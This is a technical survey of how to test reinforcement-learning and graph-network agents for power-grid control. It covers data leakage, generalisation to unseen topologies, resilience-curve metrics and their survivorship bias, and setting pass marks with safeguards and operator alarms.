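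The remedy is to keep related data in the same part of the train-test split. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that detects and locates faults on power lines, cuts each simulated recording into 50-millisecond windows that start 5 milliseconds apart. Neighbouring windows share 90% of their data, so the benchmark puts all windows from one event in the same part. For tests on new grids, it also keeps all simulations of one topology together. It calculates the constants used to scale the inputs from the training part alone, and a program checks that no topology, simulation or event appears in two parts.

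The training and test sets for a grid agent must not share time series or grid configurations. Otherwise the agent may train on data from a particular January with line 4 out and then be tested on the same January with line 3 out, which is easier than handling a new outage in a new month.

Information about the test configurations can leak into an agent even when the split is correct. Tuning the agent on those configurations inflates its score, as tuning on the validation scenarios did for one team in the 2020 competition. Searching the test configurations to choose the agent's shortlist of actions also inflates the score. Pretraining can cause a leak too, because a developer may build an agent on a general model that someone else trained on many grids, including the test grid. To address this, *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks*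 (2026) records separately which grids the general model and each task-specific model have been trained on.

The LEAP nets study also used real records from the Toulouse area of the French grid, with 2012 to May 2017 for training and the following two months for testing. Splitting by date is sound, but the records did not give the exact topology, so nobody could tell which test configurations were absent from training.

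### Six familiar outages and two new ones

Few experiments test agents that switch substations on grid configurations absent from training. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) uses imitation learning to train agents on the 14-substation grid.

De Jong and colleagues generated the examples with two slow programs, which they call experts. The greedy expert simulates the available actions and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading. The N-1 expert takes the one that gives the lowest maximum loading if any line then fails. The training data contained the N-1 expert's choices on the full grid and the greedy expert's choices on six versions of the grid, each with a different line removed. For the unseen configurations, they removed another line, either 1 or 3, and recorded the greedy expert's choices again. They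 split both datasets by month-long scenario into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data.

The training set had 196,477 decisions, and the test set for the unseen outages had 12,724. Both sets are skewed towards manageable situations, because the data exclude every day the expert failed to complete, and de Jong and colleagues chose the six training outages for how well the greedy expert handles them. Outages of 12 of the 20 lines appeared in neither set.

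### Why a graph network can carry over

The simplest design tested was a fully connected network, which takes all the readings as one long list and has separate weights for each position. When line 1 is out, its readings become 0 and its topology entries become −1. Those positions never held such values in training, so their weights may affect the output unpredictably.

A graph network instead treats each generator, load and line end as a node and links the nodes that share an electrical connection. It starts with a list of numbers h_u for each node u, calculated from that node's readings, and then updates every list several times:

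new h_u = σ(W_self·h_u + W_neighbour·Σh_v + b)

The sum covers the neighbours v of node u. The learned weights are W_self, W_neighbour and b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Within each round, every node uses the same weights, so training on an outage of line 2 also affects the network's calculations around line 1. If a line fails, its links disappear and the same formula runs on those that remain. The networks in this experiment used eight rounds, so information could travel up to eight links.

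The usual graph links two elements of a substation only if they are on the same busbar. This causes a problem that de Jong and colleagues call the busbar information asymmetry. Suppose line A and a load are on the first busbar and line C is on the second. Whether to move A to the second busbar depends partly on how heavily loaded C is, but A and C have no link, and the neural network can't distinguish C from a line at another substation. It therefore has direct information about the elements A would leave but not about those it would join.

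The heterogeneous graph network uses separate weights for three kinds of link: between elements on the same busbar, between elements on different busbars of the same substation, and between the two ends of a line. The results on familiar configurations fit the explanation. When every substation used a single busbar, the standard graph network matched the expert's choice in 94.2% of cases and the heterogeneous one in 95.3%. When at least one substation was split, they matched it in 54.8% and 64.1% of cases.

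### Agreement with the expert

The table gives the percentage of decisions on which each network chose the same action as the expert, averaged over five training runs. "Familiar" includes the full grid and the six training outages.

| Network | Familiar, training months | Familiar, test months | Unseen outages, training months | Unseen outages, test months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 79.2 | 76.6 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
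| Standard graph | 75.2 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| Heterogeneous graph | 83.2 | 78.5 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Heterogeneous graph trained on the two new networks | – | – | 86.0 | 80.7 |

If both datasets assigned the same months to training, the columns separate the effect of new demand and generation from the effect of a new outage. The first lowered the fully connected network's performance by about 3 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 44. For the heterogeneous graph network, the drops were about 5 and 15 points.

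The last row shows that the two new configurations are not harder to learn, since a graph network trained on them reached 80.7% with about a fifth as much training data. The 65.1% should therefore be compared with this 80.7% rather than with the 78.5% on familiar configurations, so the drop from not having trained on the new configurations is 15.6 points. Graph networks carried over to the new configurations much better than the fully connected one, but they did not remove the need to train on them.

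### Days completed

De Jong and colleagues then let the networks run the grid for one day at a time, in months kept out of training. A random opponent removed a line for four hours twice a day, drawing either on the six familiar lines or on the two unseen ones. Some agents had a simulation check, which tried out the network's action first and did nothing instead if the action would push line loadings beyond the limit. Others also handed control to the N-1 expert whenever a line exceeded its limit. The figures are percentages of days completed:

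| Controller | No outages | Familiar outages | Unseen outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.80 | 46.57 | 54.20 |
| Greedy expert | 99.73 | 81.79 | 86.30 |
| N-1 expert | 100.00 | 92.39 | 93.08 |
| Fully connected | 96.27 | 86.33 | 83.74 |
| Heterogeneous graph | 96.69 | 87.76 | 88.02 |
| Heterogeneous graph trained on the new networks | – | – | 92.72 |
| Fully connected, with check | 98.95 | 89.62 | 87.93 |
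| Heterogeneous graph, with check | 99.35 | 90.89 | 91.46 |
| Heterogeneous graph trained on the new networks, with check | – | – | 95.01 |
| Heterogeneous graph, with check and N-1 expert | 100.00 | 95.08 | 95.41 |

The graph agent without a check completed 87.76% of days with familiar outages and 88.02% with unseen ones, which looks like no loss at all. But doing nothing also improved, from 46.57% to 54.20%, so the unseen outages were milder. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes:

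(S_agent − S_nothing) / (100 − S_nothing)

where S is the percentage of days completed. With familiar outages, this is (87.76 − 46.57) / (100 − 46.57), or 77%. With unseen outages, it is (88.02 − 54.20) / (100 − 54.20), or 74%. The apparent small gain is a small loss.

The graph agent's loss of three points could be due to chance, because its result on unseen outages had a standard deviation of 1.78 percentage points between runs, or about 4 points on the normalised scale. The fully connected agent's loss was much clearer, as its share fell from 74% to 64%.

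The graph agent's share also depends on the use of 100% as the ceiling, which may be too high because some days may be impossible to complete. With the N-1 expert's result as the ceiling, the share falls from 90% to 87%. But the expert's result is not an upper limit, because the agents that combined a network with the expert did better than the expert alone.

Without a baseline, good results on an easier test can look like evidence of robustness. In one comparison by Oelhaf and colleagues, the error in locating a fault fell from 16.1% of the line's length on familiar data to 5.2% on shifted data. The shifted data covered only one operating state and five fault positions, and the researchers warn against treating the lower error as a sign of robustness.

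### Why accuracy and operating success diverge

The fully connected network matched the expert on barely a third of decisions with unseen outages, yet it completed almost 84% of the days in the operating test. Much of the difference comes from how the two tests were set up. Every example in the accuracy test had line 1 or line 3 out, whereas the operating test took a line out for at most eight hours of the day. For the rest of the day, the agent ran a grid with all its lines in service, as in training. A stricter operating test would keep the line out all day.

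The accuracy score also counts every departure from the expert as an error, even if the agent's action works equally well. De Jong and colleagues found signs that this happens often. In a sample of 2,500 validation examples, one of their graph networks was right 93% of the time when the most similar example had the same correct action, but only 44% of the time when it had a different one. Some nearly identical situations therefore have different "correct" actions. De Jong and colleagues also suggest that a few difficult days produce many unusual decisions, so many errors may affect only a few days.

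The expert is also not always worth copying. With unseen outages, the graph agent completed 88.02% of days, compared with 86.30% for the greedy expert, although it agreed with that expert on only 65% of decisions. Part of the reason may be that the agent had also learned from the N-1 expert, which performs better than the greedy one.

Information about the test configurations may have reached the network through the second teacher, the N-1 expert. When this expert chose actions on the full grid, it simulated the loss of every line, including lines 1 and 3. The network never received an observation with either line out, but it learned from actions chosen partly to prepare the grid for those outages. To rule this out, a tester could repeat the training without having the expert simulate the loss of lines 1 and 3.

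### What the simulation check adds

The check uses a physical calculation of flows on the current grid, so an unseen topology doesn't make it less accurate. It raised the fully connected agent's result by 3.3 percentage points with familiar outages and by 4.2 with unseen ones. With the N-1 expert as a further backup, the two types of neural network differed by less than one point on unseen outages. A high score for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the neural network itself can handle new configurations, which matters when deciding whether a pass mark applies to the network alone or to the whole system.

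On an ordinary Apple M1 processor, the average times per decision were:

| Controller | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Heterogeneous graph network | 3.8 milliseconds |
| Heterogeneous graph network, with check | 16 milliseconds |
| Greedy expert | 0.68 seconds |
| N-1 expert | 4.7 seconds |

The graph agent with a check was about 300 times faster than the N-1 expert and completed nearly as many days with unseen outages. The extra speed is not essential on this grid, because the expert's 4.7 seconds fits easily into a five-minute step. It would matter on a grid with hundreds of substations, where an expert has far more actions and outages to simulate, but the experiment does not show that the agent would also succeed on a grid of that size.

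### Transfer to a different grid

*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both a rearranged grid and a completely different one. The agents charge and discharge batteries on distribution networks to save money and keep voltages within limits. The paper normalises savings as a percentage of what an optimisation program achieves with perfect knowledge of future prices and demand, with zero meaning no better than leaving the batteries idle.

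The agents achieved roughly 75% of the possible savings on the 34-bus training network and 55% on the 69-bus one. Gao and colleagues then rearranged each network in six ways, from moving one connection to reattaching a whole branch. Most results stayed close to the originals, but one graph design fell to about 55% on two versions of the smaller network.

Unlike in the experiment by de Jong and colleagues, the fully connected agents saved about as much as the graph agents after these changes, probably because profitable charging depends mainly on electricity prices, which do not depend on the grid's layout. Voltages do depend on the layout, and on the larger grid the graph agents had fewer voltage violations than the fully connected agent in every rearrangement. How much an agent loses in a new configuration therefore depends on the task and the performance measure as well as on the type of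 neural network.

Moving to the other network was much harder. The fully connected agents could not run there because the number of inputs did not match. Graph agents trained on the 69-bus network achieved about 50% of the possible savings on the 34-bus network, and those trained on the 34-bus network achieved about 30% on the 69-bus network. These savings were about two thirds and just over half, respectively, of what agents trained on the target network achieved. Voltage violations also increased. One graph design had negative savings when moved to the smaller network, so the operator would have paid less by not using the batteries.

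A transfer test also has to be hard enough that an agent can fail it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, reports that an agent trained on the 14-substation grid survived all 200 steps, less than 17 hours, on a larger grid without retraining. All four variants tested did the same, including one that the appendix describes as taking random actions screened by a safety check. Malik gives no do-nothing result for this grid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anything the agent learned was useful on the larger grid.

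### Models that predict flows

Most research on unseen topologies concerns models that predict flows or voltages. These models estimate the state of a grid from its demand, generation and layout, but they do not choose actions as agents do, so their prediction error does not measure how well a grid is controlled. They matter here because a developer might use one in place of the physical calculation to make a simulation check faster. The check could then become unreliable in the configurations where it is most needed.

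In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (2024), Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues tested five AI models trained only on intact grids. When a grid lost one line, the models' mean squared error was 8 to 70 times as high as with intact grids. For the best model on the 14-substation grid, it rose from 0.051 to 1.467.

They then added outages to the training data. When 1% of the examples had a line out, the error on the 14-substation grid fell to between 0.14 and 0.36, and with 10% it fell to between 0.07 and 0.12. This is a large improvement, but the models had probably seen the same outages in training. If the training set still had 10,000 examples, 1% would be 100 random outages across 20 lines, and the chance that a particular line was never out would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The experiment shows that a few examples of each outage reduce the error substantially, but it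 provides little evidence about lines that never failed in training.

Adding variety to the training data helps less when the whole grid is new. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three graph models on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid. Training on all three grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, and neither matched training on the 500-bus grid. Removing extra lines and generators at random helped one model but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the resulting grids were physically impossible. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines helped more, reducing one model's error on the new grid by up to 54.6%.

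In *MxGPS*, Papaioannou, Tsantilas and colleagues (2026) use the term "topology overfitting" for models that learn the peculiarities of their training grids instead of the underlying physics. They held out whole grids from both pretraining and later training, in three different combinations. On unseen grids, their model's voltage prediction error rose by 39%, while the errors of five other models rose by between 190% and about 1,400%.

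Those percentages depend heavily on each model's error on familiar grids. MxGPS already had an error of 0.0218 there, about ten times that of the best models, and it rose to 0.0303 on unseen grids. Another model's error rose by 190%, from 0.0064 to 0.0187, but remained well below that of MxGPS. On average over the four unseen grids, MxGPS was less accurate than four of its five competitors. It was the most accurate on the unseen grid with 162 buses, and it never predicted a voltage outside the permitted range on any of the four. This comparison is possible because Papaioannou and colleagues report absolute errors as well as percentages.

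## Measuring how performance falls and recovers

Many engineers call the graph of performance during and after a disturbance a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the graph plots performance. This kind of curve can describe a grid or an agent. Researchers reduce it to a few numbers, and some ways of doing so make an agent that blacks out the grid look better than one that keeps it running.

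### The features of the curve

*Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the curve to Bruneau and colleagues. In 2003 they plotted the quality of an infrastructure's service, Q(t). If service drops suddenly and recovers steadily, the missing part of the graph is a triangle, and they used its area as the loss of resilience. For a curve of any shape, the lost area is

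A = ∫ [Q₀ − Q(t)] dt

where Q₀ is the normal level and the integral runs from the start of the disturbance to the end of the recovery.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, uses four groups of measures: area, magnitude (such as the lowest level), duration (such as the time from the lowest level back to normal) and rate (the speed of the fall or the recovery). Most system-level measures in the survey *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) also come from the curve. Some compare the curves with and without an improvement to the system. A tester could use the same comparison to measure what an agent adds to a grid.

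Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, asked 12 experts to help rank resilience indicators for infrastructure that uses AI. Lost functionality, recovery time and minimum performance ranked among the highest. The ranking used practical criteria, such as cost, available data and ease of calculation, so it is not evidence that these indicators are the best guide to harm.

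### A version for power systems

After a storm, a grid may stay at its lowest level for some time before restoration starts. Panteli and colleagues therefore replaced the triangle with a trapezoid, which Panteli (2017) presents as the ΦΛΕΠ system, named after the Greek letters for its four main measures. In simplified notation, performance falls from R₀ to R₁ between times t₀ and t₁, stays there until t₂, and returns to R₀ by t₃. In the table's example, a grid's supply falls from its normal 1,000 megawatts to 700 over one hour, stays there for two hours and recovers over three.

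| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Φ, speed of the fall | (R₀ − R₁) / (t₁ − t₀) | 300 megawatts per hour |
| Λ, depth of the fall | R₀ − R₁ | 300 megawatts |
| Ε, time at the lowest level | t₂ − t₁ | 2 hours |
| Π, speed of the recovery | (R₀ − R₁) / (t₃ − t₂) | 100 megawatts per hour |
| Lost area | Λ · [(t₁ − t₀)/2 + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂)/2] | 1,200 megawatt-hours |

Here the lost area is the energy not supplied, the most direct measure of harm to customers. From simulation data, it is

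ENS = Σ (D_t − S_t)·Δt

where D_t is demand in megawatts at step t, S_t is the power supplied and Δt is the length of a step in hours.

Panteli draws separate curves for operational resilience, measured by the generation and demand still connected, and infrastructure resilience, measured by the number of lines in service. The operational curve can recover much sooner, because power can take other routes before damaged lines are repaired. A switching agent can't repair lines, so it should get credit only for the operational curve.

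### Recovery times in real outage data

Dobson and Ekisheva (2022), in *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, examined about 62,000 automatic outages on North American grids from 2015 to 2021. They grouped outages that happened close together and studied the 352 groups with at least ten. The table gives the median time from the first restoration to various later points:

| End of the recovery | Median time |
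|---|---|
| Half of the components restored | 4.3 hours |
| 90% restored | 39.2 hours |
| 95% restored | 65.2 hours |
| All restored | 69.1 hours |

The choice of endpoint changes the measured recovery time by a factor of 16. Dobson and Ekisheva advise against using the last restoration, because its timing varies greatly and may depend on one line in snowbound mountains that customers hardly need. They recommend the point of 90% or 95% restoration, or the geometric mean of the restoration times, which varies least and has a median of 5.2 hours. The 95% point doesn't help much in small events, because with 14 outages, for example, their formula puts it almost exactly at the last restoration.

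A few very slow recoveries also distort the mean. In the eastern grid, the mean time to the last restoration was 379 hours, but the median was 72. If a tester reports only an agent's mean recovery time, that figure may mostly reflect one or two unusual episodes.

Real events don't have the neat phases of the trapezoid either. In the median event, outages continue for 2.7 hours, but the first component returns after about half an hour. Dobson (2023), in *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events*, derives a formula for the area that works despite the overlap:

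A = n·(r̄ − ō)

where n is the number of outages, r̄ is the average time at which components return and ō is the average time at which they fail. With Dobson's figures for a typical event of 14 outages, the average component is out for 16.6 hours and the area is about 232 component-hours. Cutting the number of outages by 10% reduces the area as much as cutting the average repair time by 10%. The area alone therefore can't show whether a grid withstood the storm better or recovered from it faster.

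The same formula works with customers instead of components. In *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020), Carrington, Dobson and Wang use it to measure customer-hours without power. On a transmission grid, component-hours can be high even when no customer loses power, because the grid has spare lines.

### From the grid's curve to the agent's

Tjhay and colleagues apply the curve to an agent that receives false data. According to CORDIS, the evaluation framework of the EU project behind their work has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and the project measures resilience by recovery after perturbations.

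Their performance measure is the reward. They run an episode with correct data and again with altered data, and compare the two reward curves. In simplified notation, the lost area is

A = Σ (r_t − r̃_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t with correct data and r̃_t is the reward with altered data. Using the undisturbed run as the reference is better than using the level just before the disturbance. Demand rises every morning, which can lower the reward even if nothing is wrong, and this affects both runs.

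The other measures are the time the reward takes to fall (degradation time) and to recover (restoration time), the lowest and highest points of the curve, and the similarity between the grid's states in the two runs.

Similarity between the disturbed grid's state and the original state is useful for diagnosis but is a poor test of recovery. A simple measure would be the share of topology entries that match. If three of the 57 entries on the 14-substation grid differ, the similarity is 54/57, or 95%. The disturbed grid may perform just as well in its new topology, in which case the agent has recovered without restoring the original state. But one of those three differences may instead overload a line.

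Gains can also cancel losses in the sum. If false data lowers the reward by 5 points for an hour and raises it by 5 points for another hour, the area is zero. A tester who wants to measure harm should add up the losses separately from the gains.

### Sixteen hours down and nine hours back

Tjhay and colleagues plot an example in which the reward falls for 190 steps and then takes 110 steps to recover. At five minutes a step, the decline lasts 15.8 hours and the recovery takes 9.2 hours.

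An operator has minutes to clear an overload, and Grid2Op's default limit is two steps. The fall in the example lasts 95 times that limit. An overloaded line would have tripped on the first morning, so the curve can't show one overload that the agent slowly brought under control. It may show a gradual loss of spare capacity, or the after-effects of a line that had already tripped.

The shape also differs from that of a storm. In the North American data, components fail within about three hours and take days to return, whereas the agent's reward fell more slowly than it recovered. This may be because false data causes a series of slightly poor actions instead of a single sudden loss. The daily cycle of demand could also explain it, since the fall and recovery together take 25 hours. A shortage of spare capacity reduces reward slightly at night and much more at the evening peak, so the gap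 between the two curves could widen and narrow over a day even if the agent acts equally well throughout.

Repeating the same disturbance at different hours would distinguish between these explanations. If the reward always recovers in the early morning, falling demand is probably the cause. If it always recovers about nine hours after its lowest point, the agent is more likely to be the cause.

Degradation and restoration times on this scale are relevant to operating costs and spare capacity, but not to emergencies. For emergencies, the tester can count the consecutive steps for which any line exceeds its limit, and even two are too many under the default rules. Because the simulator moves in five-minute steps, it can't distinguish an agent that clears an overload in one minute from one that takes four, although the difference could determine whether a real line trips.

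### How a blackout can improve the score

The learned adversary cut the agent's survival time to below 30% of normal but produced the fewest degradations, 0.38 per 1,000 steps. Judged by degradation rate alone, the agent would wrongly appear to have coped best with this attack.

The likely explanation is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to count. A blackout ends the episode, so there are no later steps in which the agent's performance could fall. If the agent normally completes all 8,064 steps, it survived fewer than 2,420 on average under this attack. At 0.38 degradations per 1,000 steps, that is less than one per episode, even though more than 70% of the episodes must have ended early.

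Two hypothetical agents show how strong the bias can be. Agent C completes the episode, but its performance drops by 10% eight times, for an hour each time. Agent D has one such drop, which ends in a blackout at step 2,400.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 8,064 | 2,400 |
| Degradations per 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Lost area up to the end of the run | 0.8 hours | 0.1 hours |
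| Lost area up to the planned end of the test | 0.8 hours | 472.1 hours |

D looks better on the middle two measures because those measures stop counting when the grid fails. The last row counts performance as zero for the remaining 5,664 steps, or 472 hours.

The study's figures for lost area have a similar problem. Under random faults, the lost area was 145.91 when the probability of a fault was 40% but only 77.96 when it was 100%, even though the faults did more damage at 100%. That was the only setting at which random faults reduced the agent's reward or survival time by more than 10% from normal.

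Early blackouts could also explain this if the calculation stops when the episode ends. Chance may have played a part, since the averages come from only 35 episodes, and gains may have cancelled losses. Reporting the number of steps survived beside each episode's area would show which explanation is right. Until then, the lost area is not a reliable way to rank the disturbances by severity.

Tjhay and colleagues also define degradation and restoration times per episode but report them per 1,000 steps, which makes them easy to misread. If an agent's performance declined for 190 steps in a full episode, the reported figure would be 23.6. A reader who took that as the length of the decline in steps would think it lasted two hours instead of sixteen. Converting the figure back to steps per episode requires the number of steps the agent survived, which changes with every disturbance.

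The study's robustness measures do not have this weakness. The fall in total reward includes all the reward the agent failed to earn after the blackout, so it correctly ranks the learned adversary as the worst of the three sources. A tester should distrust a resilience score that differs so sharply from this ranking.

### Repairing the measures

The simplest fix is to choose the end of the test in advance, set performance to zero from the blackout until then, and calculate every area over the full period. Rates should likewise use the planned number of steps.

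This makes the penalty depend on the date. In a 28-day test, a blackout on the second day is penalized about ten times as heavily as one on the 26th, although customers would suffer equally from both. The results should therefore report the number of blackouts separately. An operator who knows roughly how long it takes to restore supply could instead set the penalty for each blackout to that many hours.

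Setting performance to zero after a blackout doesn't work for every reward. The voltage-control agent in Chung and Zhang's experiment had an average reward of −7.11 with correct data, so a zero would count as an improvement. A physical measure such as megawatts supplied avoids this problem, because supplying nothing is always the worst result.

Energy not supplied is the obvious physical unit, but under Grid2Op's default rules it stays at zero until the episode ends, because cutting off any customer counts as a failure. It can't show that an agent is getting close to trouble. The tester needs a second measure for the period before that, such as the excess flow on overloaded lines:

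O = Σ max(0, F_l,t − F_l,max)·Δt

The sum covers all lines l and steps t, where F_l,t is the flow and F_l,max is the limit. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts that carries 110 megawatts for two steps (1/6 of an hour) adds 10 × 1/6, or 1.7 megawatt-hours. A useful third measure is the number of single outages that would overload the grid at each step, because it rises before any line passes its limit.

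The tester should also decide before the test what counts as recovery. One workable definition is the first moment at which the loss falls to a set level ε and stays there for a set time h. Suppose the losses at successive five-minute steps after a disturbance are

20%, 12%, 4%, 9%, 7%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 3%, 2%.

With ε at 5%, the loss first meets the threshold after 15 minutes, but it rises above it again at the next step. If the loss has to stay within the threshold for at least four steps, recovery takes 30 minutes. Under the same four-step requirement, recovery takes 15 minutes with ε at 10% and 35 minutes with ε at 3%, and all of these settings are defensible.

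Average recovery times also have survivorship bias if they leave out the cases in which the agent never recovered. Suppose one agent recovers from six out of ten disturbances, always in 20 minutes, and the other four end in blackouts. Another agent recovers from all ten in 35 minutes. The first agent has the shorter average recovery time, but it recovers from only 60% of disturbances within an hour, compared with 100% for the second.

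Medians also work if the tester ranks every blackout as longer than any recovery. The geometric mean that Dobson and Ekisheva recommend for repairs does not work here, because a blackout has no finite recovery time. It suits their data because every outage in it eventually ended. The tester also needs to leave enough time after the last disturbance for the agent to recover, or some episodes will end before it does.

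### One curve and many curves

A performance curve shows the outcome of a single event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a study of how researchers measure resilience, points out that a collection of curves reveals more about a system's general capacity to cope. For an agent, the collection should cover different disturbances at different times of day.

Averaging the performance curves across episodes before measuring them can hide large drops. Suppose that in each of ten episodes performance falls by half for one hour, each time in a different hour. The average curve shows a 5% loss lasting ten hours. It easily meets a requirement that performance never fall by more than 20%, even though every episode violates that requirement.

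Each episode loses 0.5 hours of full performance, and so does the average curve (0.05 × 10). Dobson proves in general for outage data that the area of the mean curve equals the mean of the areas. This rule doesn't hold for depth or duration, so the tester has to measure those in each episode before averaging.

### What brings performance back

A performance curve that returns to normal doesn't show what caused the recovery. The agent may have corrected the problem without retraining, its developers may have retrained it, or the grid and its operators may have restored performance without the agent's help.

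Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure recovery by a fixed policy, meaning an agent whose network no longer changes. They let a disturbance act, stop it, and start a new episode from the state it left behind. Their measure of resilience is the expected reward from there:

J = E[Σ γ^t·r_t], starting from the disturbed state.

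Robustness is the expected reward while the disturbance acts. The experiments cover 18 tasks in which several agents cooperate. Three of the tasks involve voltage control and are based on data from a real power grid. The others involve robot hands, drones and traffic signals.

When disturbances were mild, agents that performed well in normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances became more severe, and robustness and resilience were then only weakly related to each other. Some agents recovered well from unusual states but failed under continuous noise, and others did the reverse. Resilience to false observations also poorly predicted resilience to disturbances in the agents' actions or their environment.

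Part of the link under mild disturbances may come from the definition. A mild disturbance leaves a state that is almost normal, so the reward from there is bound to resemble the ordinary reward. Each agent also starts from the state it reached itself, so an agent that withstood the disturbance well has an easier recovery. A tester can measure recovery alone by saving a set of disturbed states and starting every agent from them.

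Li and colleagues also found that robustness and resilience could keep changing during training after ordinary performance levelled off. A developer who keeps only the final version may therefore miss a more resilient one from earlier in the run.

Retraining is slower. In the experiment by de Jong and colleagues, training on the new outages raised the share of days completed by almost five percentage points, but collecting new examples, training and testing would take much longer than the few minutes available during an overload. The retrained network is also a new agent, so the old test results don't automatically apply to it.

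The grid can recover by itself when demand falls at night, or when the simulator allows a line to return to service. Outside simulation, repair crews and operators do most of the restoration. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grids, reports that restoration times have shortened and that the grid recovered from Hurricane Helene in half the average time for earlier hurricanes, despite a record number of transmission outages. If a utility had installed an agent during those years, its recovery times would have improved whether or not the agent helped.

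In a simulator, the tester can separate these causes by running the same disturbed state several times. Suppose false readings have led an agent into a poor topology, and performance is 40% below normal. Two hours later, the results might be:

| Run from the same state | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| No action | 25% |
| Fixed agent, readings still false | 18% |
| Fixed agent, readings correct again | 10% |
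| Retrained agent, readings correct again | 6% |

Falling demand accounts for 15 points of the recovery, since performance recovers by that much without any action. The fixed agent adds 7 points while its data is still wrong and another 8 once the data is correct. The retrained agent adds the last 4 points, which would not have been available on the day because that agent did not yet exist.

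## Setting a pass mark: safeguards, sample size and worst cases

A pass mark lets an operator use a definition of robustness to decide whether a particular agent is acceptable. Before choosing the mark, the operator has to settle what it applies to, how many test runs it requires and whether it limits the average result or the worst one.

### Which system is on trial

The pass mark can apply to the agent alone, to the agent with a power-flow check and a fallback controller, or to all of these with a human operator. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which gives no firm guarantee against a rare catastrophic action, so Malik argues for putting the safeguard in the system around the agent rather than relying on the agent alone. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on making AI systems dependable, likewise treats monitoring and fallback as part of the design of grid control.

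An operator deciding whether to install an agent should judge the agent and its safeguards together, because that whole system will act on the grid. The agent's result without safeguards still matters, since safeguards can fail. Suppose an agent chooses a disastrous action in 2% of runs and a safety check blocks 95% of those actions. The system then fails in 0.1% of runs. If false data also misleads the check so that it blocks none of them, the failure rate returns to 2%.

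The draft third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, dated December 2025, accepts that a system can be robust because it hands control to an operator in time. The test then measures how well it detects the need for a handover. But detection is only half of a rescue:

f_system = f_agent · (1 − w·s)

Here f_agent is the share of runs in which the agent would fail without help, w is the share of those failures that come with a timely warning, and s is the share of warned failures that the operator prevents. A simulation without people can measure f_agent and w, but not s.

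### Alarms in the 2021 competition

The 2021 competition, Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust, scored agents partly on their alarms. Marot and colleagues represented the operator's limited time with an attention budget. Each alarm used one point, the budget regained 1.5 points a day up to three, and an agent with less than one point could not raise an alarm.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, and scored highest at 35 minutes. The agent also had to name one of three areas of the grid, and lost a third of the marks for naming the wrong one. An agent scored 100 for completing the week, however many alarms it had raised, and −200 for failing without a valid alarm.

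The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warnings of five of its eight failures, and the runner-up gave valid warnings of four of its eight. Their scores imply that eight of those nine warnings were for the wrong area.

The winner also raised an alarm before each of the other seven failures. In six of them, the best-timed alarm came ten minutes before the failure, just too late to count, and in the seventh it came 75 minutes before. If an operator could respond in ten minutes, the winner's warning rate would be 100% instead of 63%. The time window therefore has to be based on measured operator response times.

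With the warning window unchanged, the winner's failure rate would fall from 8/24 (33%) to 3/24 (12.5%) if an operator prevented every failure that came with a valid warning, and to 23% if the operator prevented half of them. The competition had no operator, so it provides no evidence for either of the lower rates.

### Counting warnings

| | Grid fails | Grid survives |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | Useful warning | False alarm |
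| Alarm too late | Late warning | – |
| No alarm | Missed failure | Correct silence |

A tester should report the shares of failures that had a useful warning, a late warning and no warning, along with the number of false alarms per day. Without the false alarm count, an agent could get a perfect warning rate by sounding the alarm constantly.

The 2021 winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day. If that rate held the whole time it kept the grid running, it raised about 83 alarms, or 17 for each failure with a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have come at dangerous moments that the agent then handled by itself.

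False alarms are harder to count in a real control room, because an alarm that leads the operator to prevent a failure looks false afterwards. Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026), in *A test and validation framework for grid data analytics*, describe a similar problem in forecasting overloads. If operators keep preventing overloads, the historical data contains none, and a model trained on it may never predict one. The paper's remedy is to estimate what would have happened without their intervention.

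In a simulator, the tester can find out directly by restoring the state at the time of the alarm and letting the agent continue alone. Liu and Tian (2026) used this kind of replay to train a failure predictor in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*. They restored 2,860 grid states that followed an outage and tried several actions from each, for 22,880 runs in total.

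### Predicting an agent's failure

The 2021 alarms relied mostly on hand-written rules. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained separate programs to predict failure from the state of the grid. They ran a do-nothing agent and two topology agents on 1,662 simulated weeks of the 118-substation grid, repeating each week ten times with different random outages, and collected 39,635 failures.

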